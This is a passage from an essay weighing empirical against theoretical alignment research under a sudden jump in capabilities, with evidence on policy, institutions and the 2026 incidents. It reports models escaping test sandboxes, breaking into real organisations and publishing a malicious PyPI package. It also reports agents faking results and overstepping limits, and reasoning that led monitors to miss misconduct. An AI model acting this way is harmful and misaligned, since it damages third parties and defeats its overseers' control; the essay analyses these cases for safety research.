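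Governments also have more access to AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings. The British government plans to invest another £120 million in its AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI runs the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 research grants in February 2026.

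If a jump left weeks to react, these arrangements would save time because the company would know whom to call, and the testers would already have agreements, secure facilities and experience. But outside testers might still be asking for more data when a decision was due. METR's assessment covered four weeks from mid-February, and METR did not publish it until May. To investigate agents' behaviour at OpenAI, METR planned two days on the company's premises, but OpenAI invited it back twice because the first data had limitations.

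The company would also have to cooperate. METR let each participant in its risk assessment withdraw silently, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims, partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The US government had asked developers not to share models with AISI before release, but it reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

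CAISI's testing is voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Collin Burns, who led OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, gave up equity in Anthropic to run CAISI, but the administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. A jump in capabilities could make such problems more likely, because a company or government that suddenly gained a huge lead would have new reasons to keep outsiders away from the model.

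### People

The best figures on training come from MATS, a non-profit whose research fellowships pair newcomers with experienced mentors. Over four years, MATS has supported 446 fellows, who have co-authored more than 150 papers. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. Alumni helped found Apollo Research, among other organizations.

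It is hard to tell from these figures what the fellows would have done without MATS, because it chooses people who already want to do this work. Successful alumni are also more likely to answer surveys, as *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns about a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. Some alumni end up making AI more capable. In an earlier survey, MATS listed three working on capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic.

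MATS is moving to three fellowships a year, and a typical cohort now has about 120 fellows. At that size, it would train about 360 people a year, compared with 446 in its first four years. The size of the whole field is less clear. One participant in an online debate guessed that 100 to 1,000 people worked on interpretability as their day job, a range too wide to tell how much difference another cohort makes.

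People are probably the asset most likely to stay useful after a jump, since they can change what they work on. A team that has investigated deception in one model could start on a very different model immediately, even if none of its old methods worked. But if a jump left only weeks for alignment work, there would be no time to train new people. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, and Cotra thought a software engineer might need six to twelve months to retrain in machine learning.

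Researchers would also need access to the new model. After one incident, OpenAI reportedly restricted even its own employees' access to the model mainly responsible. That may be good security, but after a jump, a similar restriction could prevent most of the people who had spent years preparing from helping. If the jump left no time, they could help only through what they had already built or persuaded others to do.

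### AI systems as alignment researchers

A few weeks would allow much more progress if AI systems could do the research. In experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, AI agents found better training methods within days because people had already built the benchmarks, training code and computing environments the agents needed. Supporters of empirical work can therefore argue that far more productive researchers will later use the infrastructure built today.

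Shlegeris has said that such systems could do alignment research in the usual sense or help with the routine work of alignment, such as reading large numbers of plans from other AIs and picking out suspicious ones. He also notes that the hope of handing research over to slightly superhuman systems relies partly on AGI developing gradually. If capabilities jumped suddenly, people would have to choose between older models, which they understand better, and a far more capable new one that nobody has had time to test.

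People need to be able to check the results of alignment work. METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgment or an understanding of adversaries, and a good deal of alignment research needs both.

The work that AI can't take over limits how much it speeds up the rest. Suppose AI can take over a fraction *f* of a project and does that part *s* times as fast as people, while people do the remainder at their usual speed. If the two parts have to happen one after the other, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

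1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

If AI takes over half of the work and does it 20 times as fast as people, a team can do almost six weeks of work in three. If a jump in capabilities makes the AI 1,000 times as fast, the team can still do only about six weeks of work in that time, because people are doing the other half. But if people can check enough of the results to hand over 90% of the work, the team can do about 21 weeks of work in three with the slower AI and about 30 with the faster one. Better ways of checking results could therefore matter far more than a faster AI researcher.

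Safety teams also need to be able to trust the AI agents that help them. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about takeover but less so about research, since an agent that fakes a result to get a good score could mislead a safety team without any larger plan.

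If people can check a result easily and reliably, they don't need to trust the AI that produced it. They can safely accept a formal proof of the right statement even from a source they distrust. They need much more trust when an AI recommends which experiment to run or argues that a new model is safe. Shlegeris compares the problem to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and learned what they were like only once they had power. Shlegeris proposes giving a model what appears to be a real chance to do something catastrophic and watching what it does. After a jump in capabilities, the model might recognize that the situation is staged.

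Shlegeris later said that his talk about this kind of plan had been far too relaxed. He estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed such a plan to deploy transformative AI within ten years, and called that risk unacceptable. So he sees AI helpers as a fallback for a dire situation, and would much rather that developers slowed down near the end and had better arguments for safety.

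### What the indirect value adds

The illustrative example gave empirical work 0.05 percentage points in a jump world, with only a small allowance for indirect benefits. Suppose tools, institutions, trained people and AI researchers are worth another 0.1 points there. The total for empirical work becomes

0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.1) = 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32

Empirical work's score is up from 0.24, while theory's stays at 0.18. A jump would now have to be about 95% likely, up from 86%, for the two to score equally. If theory adds 0.3 points in a jump world, it scores 0.26, which was enough to reverse the ranking before but no longer is.

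But 0.1 points is a large benefit to expect from one more year of a researcher's work. If half of all jumps leave no time to react, and indirect benefits are worthless in those, the year has to add 0.2 points in the other half to average 0.1. That is as much as a year of theory adds in the example, and theory is meant to help with jumps directly.

The value of each additional person may also have fallen already. Inspect has more than 240 contributors, so another one probably adds much less than the first few did. Cotra thought the value of joining a field often rises at first, because newcomers need mentors and colleagues, and falls once the field is crowded. In 2021 she placed empirical alignment work near the rising stage, but it may have moved past that since.

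Other kinds of research also train people and build institutions, so only differences in how much they do so affect the ranking. METR, for example, began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded to work on theory. If theory also gets an extra 0.1 points in jump worlds, it scores 0.26 to empirical work's 0.32, and the break-even probability falls back to 86%. If theory gets half that bonus, it scores 0.22 and the break-even probability is 90%.

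Cotra thinks theoretical work often depends on inspiration or a hard-to-define kind of taste, whereas many software engineers could contribute to experiments under a good lead researcher. Empirical work can therefore absorb more people. But if good ideas turn out to be scarcer than engineers, a large empirical workforce may not be what people need after a jump in capabilities. One reader of Shlegeris's argument asked what it would take to steadily improve researchers' ability to propose better approaches, instead of improving approaches that everyone knows are insufficient.

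Some of what public institutes do also can't be credited to empirical alignment work. CAISI mainly tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and Zero Energy measures skill at hacking. Governments have their own reasons to pay for such tests. Petri is more clearly a product of alignment research, since it is meant to find model behavior that developers don't want.

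Training could do some harm if recruits learn to see only the problems their tools can measure. Someone who has spent three years lowering a deception score may be quick to trust a new model that scores well, and after a jump in capabilities that habit would be worse than having no score. This could happen even to someone who joined the field to work on its hardest questions, so it is a separate problem from the field attracting people who prefer easy ones. Yudkowsky has asked researchers to list the conditions their methods depend on. Trainees could do this before each test, and it would take them little time.

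## Evidence for policy

If the best way to survive a sudden jump in capabilities is to slow AI development beforehand, someone has to persuade governments and companies to do so while AI still looks manageable. Experiments on existing models could supply the evidence. This may be their most valuable use if a jump occurs, because the evidence only has to change a decision in time, while an alignment technique has to carry over to later systems.

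Suppose that slowing down before a jump would add 10 percentage points to the chance of success in a jump world, and that one more year of a researcher's experiments makes a slowdown 1 percentage point more likely. The year then adds 0.1 points in a jump world by making a slowdown more likely. Adding the 0.05 points from the illustrative example and the 0.1 supposed for tools, institutions and people gives 0.25, which is more than theory's 0.2. Empirical work would then be the better choice however likely a jump is. But a full percentage point is a lot to expect from one researcher, since at that rate a hundred could make a slowdown certain within a year. The experiments could even make a slowdown less likely if they mostly reassure people.

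### Anthropic's plan to sound the alarm

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats alignment research as a source of evidence for policy if alignment proves very hard. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and warn the world's institutions so that they could work to stop the development of dangerous AI.

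This is close to the argument from tractability but adds a second purpose. Anthropic wanted its research to help most in intermediate scenarios, where it expected research to have the largest effect, and to provide a warning in pessimistic ones, where it expected research to do little to reduce the risk directly. The same experiments can serve both purposes, because repeated failure to make models safe is evidence that the problem may be insoluble.

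However, Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. If capabilities jumped suddenly, this rule would matter more than any single experiment, since every test before the jump could show no problems.

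Anthropic made the idea more concrete in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If tests showed that a model had passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. It committed to pausing if it couldn't do so in time. It also hoped that evidence of a model passing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act.

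When Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its policy in February, it explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company took precautions anyway, but admitted that its uncertainty made a "weak external case" for action across the industry. Measurement would fall even further behind if capabilities jumped suddenly.

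The third version also dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Passing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed one. They add that the commitment was never unconditional, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

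Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it could conclude that the risk from the whole industry is too high and still not pause. Williams and Freund, who came to view the new policy fairly favourably, doubt that such a report would show as credibly as a pause that the company thinks the danger is serious. They are probably right, because a company gives up a great deal by pausing, which gives outsiders reason to believe its warning.

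### From testing to law

Experiments can influence law through company policies like this one. After Anthropic published its framework, 11 other companies adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund say that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out the EU act's requirements in more detail. Anthropic also says that the principles behind the voluntary standards helped inform early AI policy, and that governments have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

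Both accounts support the claim that company frameworks influenced law, although Anthropic is describing its own influence and neither account explains how the drafters made their choices. The evidence that experiments shaped the frameworks is weaker. Anthropic wrote the first version of its framework to deal with risks that did not yet exist, so the policy came before most of the results that were supposed to trigger it. Lawmakers adopted the practice of assessing models, but the claim that any particular finding influenced them is only an inference.

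SB 53 appears to reflect research on deception more specifically. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Researchers had already produced such behaviour in experiments, and the exception makes little sense unless the drafters knew about this kind of test. But the wording doesn't show that the experiments won any votes for the bill, or that the clause would be missing without them.

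### The incidents of 2026

Break-ins at real organizations provoked a more visible political reaction. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that develops open-source AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems while attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

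In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and the email account required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

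Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident while changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognize a real system. In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly and reasoned in a biased way that favoured continuing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The break-ins were accidents during tests of hacking skill, but alignment experiments were needed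 to show that a wrong network setting only partly explained them.

The incidents also showed the limits of alignment testing. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated. However, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

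The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble with Mythos 5 in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, presumably because of the incident, but this change affects only how one public body runs its tests.

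The first link, from the incidents to a political response, is well documented in the US Congress. On August 10, a group of 19 House members asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, citing the break-ins by both companies' models. In another letter, 23 members complained to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had not released the relevant logs. In September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

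Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the OpenAI incident dominated much of it. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

The incidents' effect on legislation is harder to trace. Representative Greg Casar helped lead the August letters and then sponsored the House version of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, so the break-ins probably contributed. But in the week Sanders announced the bill, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Lawmakers appeared to be responding to him as well, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach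 of AI startup*. Two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed.

President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the incidents influenced the accord. Even if they did, the companies only made promises, and the accord set no legal limit on what they build.

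### A company decides to slow down

The best-documented chain from evidence to policy leads to a decision by Anthropic. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He linked to METR's investigation when describing the swarm, so outside researchers seem to have shaped his view of it.

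Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors. The proposals include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

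Amodei states the causal link himself, though as a chief executive he may have motives he doesn't mention. But six weeks is a small slowdown. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This allows for the pessimistic scenario of 2023, but Anthropic would decide when the evidence is strong enough, and it has a large commercial interest in the answer.

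The argument combines observed misbehaviour with a forecast of capability. Any case for a slowdown based on evidence from weak systems would probably have to do the same, and it depends on some time passing between the first informative misbehaviour and the first dangerous system. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently as agents. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, useful evidence arrives only once models are fairly capable, and capabilities could jump before it does.

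### Problems that stay hidden

More time would not help if the danger became harder to see as models improved. John Wentworth raised this possibility in a 2022 reply to Shlegeris. Developers may train away the problems they can see and leave the hidden ones, so the danger may never become more obvious than it is now.

Anthropic's follow-up shows how hard it is to tell whether this is happening. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training had reduced biased reasoning. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one. The drop may be a real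 improvement, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how the models behave when the stakes are real.

Good behaviour in current models can also reassure people too much. Shah treats it as weak evidence about later systems. Suppose that 95% of models with safe successors pass a certain test, and that 90% of models with dangerous successors also pass, because they are still too weak to misbehave. Someone who started with a 50% estimate of danger should lower it to about 49% after a pass, but raise it to 67% after a failure. These percentages are invented, but a pass is weak evidence whenever almost every model passes. A government that took a pass as proof of safety would judge the risk less accurately than one that had never seen the test.

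Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving a safety problem can do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the AI without solving it. Solving the legible problems removes the reasons to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

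Dai's argument counts against experiments that fix problems everyone already worries about, and supports experiments that expose neglected ones. The re-runs of Mythos 5 exposed a neglected problem by producing evidence that an apparent configuration error was reckless behaviour. One comment under Dai's post adds that once researchers have made a problem legible, continuing to work on a solution may do harm if other problems are still illegible, so they should be ready to move on.

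Dai assumes that leaders will hold back deployment while a legible problem remains. One commenter doubted this because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders ignore problems they understand, then solving those problems doesn't bring deployment forward by much, and Dai's objection to solving them is much weaker. But evidence can lead to a slowdown only if leaders respond to it, so the commenter's point weakens the case for empirical work as a source of evidence at least as much as it weakens Dai's objection.

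A different reply, which Dai reconstructs from Paul Christiano's defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback, is that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can tackle a less legible one. Another commenter observed that legibility comes in degrees, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to clarify it. This fits the record on biological risk, where Anthropic learned how little its tests could establish by trying to run a safety policy that relied on them.

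Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize a conference that attracts theoretical alignment researchers, takes a more favourable view of frightening demonstrations. He finds them less exciting than deep science but thinks they probably influence policy much more than a long essay on conceptual alignment. His view carries some weight because he also considers theoretical research neglected and possibly crucial. The events of 2026 only partly support him. The letters from Congress cited attacks on real organizations, and lawmakers can more easily dismiss a staged demonstration because somebody designed it to look alarming. If capabilities jump suddenly, staged demonstrations may be the only kind available until it is too late.

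### What would count as evidence of a coming jump

A weak model's misbehaviour doesn't show that a jump in capabilities is coming, since the model could behave the same way before a gradual rise. A government could accept every published result on deception and still plan to deal with the problem one model at a time.

Evidence of a jump would have to concern capability itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace by fitting several curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, to past results on four measures of capability, then comparing how well each curve predicts results it was not fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, though faster progress alone is not a jump.

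Whether progress counts as a sudden jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a claim about a big leap needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. For example, if successive models score 50%, 90% and 99% on a test, the second gain is less than a quarter of the first in percentage points but slightly larger in log-odds, so the scores alone can't settle whether progress slowed.

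Developers could avoid part of this difficulty by writing down, before training a model, how well past trends suggest it will do on a wide range of tasks, given the planned inputs. If the model beat most of these predictions by far more than its predecessors had beaten theirs, that would be evidence that earlier systems had become a poor guide. Small trials of a new training method might give earlier warning, especially if the method's advantage grew with the size of the model. The sudden failure of a safeguard would be weaker evidence, because alignment might change abruptly even while capability rises smoothly.

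Outsiders might never see the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the company relied substantially on private evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A developer that discovered a method that could cause a jump would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret, and the trial that revealed the method might come only weeks before the full training run.

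Any case for slowing down before a jump will therefore probably rest on uncertainty about whether one is coming, and policymakers may not accept that as a reason for a costly halt. In June 2026 Amodei recalled that it had been hard to convince most of them that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense before AI's radical effects had appeared. He wrote that safety advocates had so far concentrated on policies that keep options open, prepare for a fast reaction or give the world better insight. The off-switch that MIRI wants is one such policy, since governments could build it without agreeing that a jump is likely.

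## Whether the work would happen anyway, and whether it speeds up AI

In the illustrative example, a year of empirical work counts for 1.0 percentage point in a gradual world and 0.05 in a jump world. The 1.0 is too high if AI companies would soon have run the same experiments themselves. The 0.05 may really be negative, because work that makes AI more useful can also bring dangerous AI sooner.

Both worries arise from the commercial value of alignment work. Rohin Shah told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that making sure models do good things and not bad things had become "sort of the bottleneck" to useful products. Companies had capable enough models but weren't sure they could direct them. A company will pay people to remove a bottleneck like that, whether or not anyone there worries about catastrophe. Removing it also brings forward the products and their revenue.

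### Industry's own reasons to do the work

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the number of people working on alignment depends on whether AI progresses gradually or suddenly. If progress is gradual, industry will do much of the work for its own reasons. Before a sudden jump, the people who worry about catastrophe do most of it, because hardly anyone else has had a reason to start. One more researcher who worries about catastrophe therefore adds proportionally more to the total effort if there is a jump.

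This can reverse the advantage that gradual worlds have on tractability. Suppose that 10,000 people work on alignment in a gradual world but only 500 do before a jump, and that each doubling of the field adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. One more researcher then shifts the log-odds 20 times as far in the jump world. That nearly cancels the 25-fold advantage that gradual worlds have if the chance of success is 50% there and 1% in a jump world. If a jump is 80% likely, about three quarters of the researcher's expected effect comes from the jump world. This favours work that still applies after a jump, which may not include experiments on today's models.

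The figure of 1.0 is a marginal value, so it should already account for industry's efforts. But someone who estimates it by imagining a successful experiment could easily forget that a company might have run the same experiment a year later. If companies would have produced 30% of the benefit anyway, empirical work scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.04 = 0.18, the same as theory.

Steven Byrnes replied to Shlegeris that research needs calendar time. A company that hires a thousand people late can run many experiments at once, but it can't choose the second experiment in a series before the first has finished. Early work can therefore be valuable even if industry later spends far more, but only for the head start it gives, which is usually worth less than the whole result.

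A head start also requires models good enough for the experiment. Paul Christiano says, in the discussion under his 2023 retrospective on his human-feedback research, that he had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on fairly small language models. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He finds the most compelling argument against his work's impact to be that people could have waited for larger models and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small ones. Byrnes's reply therefore supports theory, and experiments that researchers can already run on small models, more than it supports methods that need a model nobody has built.

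In a comment on *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's critical history of the field (Ngo, 2026), Raemon builds on Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems. Raemon argues that companies will solve the obvious problems whatever safety researchers do, and that after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, researchers have roughly the same amount of time to use the evidence, however early the incident happens. On this view, helping companies reach that point sooner only uses up years that could have gone to less commercial problems.

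Another commenter objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to stop until somebody solves it. Researchers might not have as much time afterwards. But the commenter accepted a weaker version of Raemon's claim, that one person's work matters less on a problem that already attracts attention and money.

Companies can also do the work badly. Shah thought it reasonably plausible that a company would use the wrong technique to align a powerful system when the right experts could have recommended a cheaper and safer one. He expected most of his impact to come from advising a company, probably DeepMind, on which technique to use. If he is right, estimating from headcount overstates how much of an outside researcher's work a company's alignment staff would duplicate.

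### What companies still neglect

Evidence about what companies underfund in 2026 is mostly testimony. Ngo knows of only two attempts inside OpenAI at more principled research on supervising stronger systems, and he says neither went very far. He thinks Anthropic does much less research that even tries to find general facts about models than research that also improves capabilities.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising work that people struggle to check, disagrees with Ngo about much else, but he doubts that speeding up a favourite AI company is anyone's best way to improve the world. He would rather people worked at places such as METR, Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute, or on a developer's safety team. Another commenter thinks most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do much more good at an independent or government evaluator.

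The failures of 2026 are consistent with this. METR's researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, and the company's audits missed the recklessness that Mythos 5 later showed. Anthropic paid for both kinds of test, so it was not ignoring the problem. But a company has less reason to search hard for a fault that customers won't notice, especially if finding it would delay a release. Wentworth's worry about concealed problems leads to the same prediction. Hostile testing of safeguards and slow studies of how training generalizes are therefore less likely to duplicate industry's work than developing another method for making a chatbot follow instructions.

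### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Ngo's history is mainly about whether alignment work speeds up AI. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI meant their early work on human feedback as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people can't judge without help. A series of papers applied the method to language models, ending with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

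Ngo says the next step in supervision mostly never happened. He thinks a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done very little of the engineering differently. Beth Barnes of METR thinks the comparison between the two models probably makes InstructGPT look better than it is, because OpenAI trained it to please the same raters. Ngo later agreed that correcting for this could shrink the difference a lot.

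In 2021 John Schulman's team at OpenAI was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that this counted as alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. Another OpenAI researcher from that period says he told everyone involved that this was a poor reason. A former member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and as Ngo understands it, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code.

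Something similar happened at DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he and Jack Rae started the company's first large language model in 2020. He later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted the method would work but concluded that a real chatbot needed it. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant partly so researchers would have something to align.

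This history weakens the common defence that somebody else would have built these systems anyway. Safety-minded people were deeply involved in the ChatGPT-like systems of all three companies in 2022, so the "somebody else" was largely other safety-minded people. They might have held back together, though other laboratories would presumably have built such systems eventually. Anthropic did hold back an early Claude chatbot, according to Amodei, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first.

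Ngo objects to the reasoning people use to defend work that may speed up AI, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. He argues that events could have gone so many ways without a person's work that someone who wants the job, the money or the sense of importance can always find one in which the work helps. He compares this to an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. He wants people to state in advance what would change their minds. He also wants them to treat uncheckable claims about what would have happened otherwise as rationalization, unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity, for instance by criticizing an employer.

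The argument from tractability is open to this charge because it relies on marginal effects that nobody can measure. The case for theory is open to it too. Ngo now works on agent foundations, and one commenter pointed out that his criticisms of the field have also brought him status. Another commenter preferred a community where people earnestly try to compare alternatives, with some rationalization, to one whose rules forbid trying. That seems right for choosing research, since a funder who refuses to estimate marginal effects still has to give the money to someone. The funder could at least ask for estimates from people who won't receive the money.

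Marks says he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so he should change course if those choices did more harm than good. He isn't convinced that they did. He argues that progress on alignment almost inevitably makes AI more valuable, so the fact that it sped up AI doesn't settle whether it did more harm than good. He can imagine a worse present in which AI systems cause far more havoc, don't write out their reasoning, or are nearly useless for tasks that no program can check. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks most of that was luck.

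### How many weeks human feedback cost

Christiano published his defence about two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that human feedback had so far made little difference to companies' income, since a model can learn almost as much by imitating good answers, and that companies would have adopted human feedback once it became profitable. He also thought researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study its failures or build anything better on it. He guessed that his own contribution had brought powerful AI closer by days.

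Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and he thought human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT led to around $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that human feedback mattered less than the chat format, easy access, and the public's failure to notice how good language models had already become.

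The gap between Christiano and Habryka narrowed when they compared estimates in the discussion under Christiano's retrospective. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka said eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into general AI and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback, which would be at least four to eight weeks.

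Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is some evidence that human feedback mattered commercially. Microsoft had apparently trained it without this kind of feedback, and its behaviour was so erratic that Habryka called it economically unviable. Ngo also cites Sydney. But Habryka was relying on another commenter's guesses about the training, and at least one participant thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly. Sydney therefore can't show how well a careful company could have done without human feedback.

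One reader argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work could have done no good either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most science. This is a good answer, but it applies to harms as well. A commenter on Ngo's history says that people who think speeding everything up makes it safer are committing "a kind of accounting fraud", because they count only the good effects as depending on them. If a research project brings a safety method forward by a year, and the method makes AI more profitable, the estimate has to include a year of the safety benefit and a year of the added profitability.

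### The overhang argument

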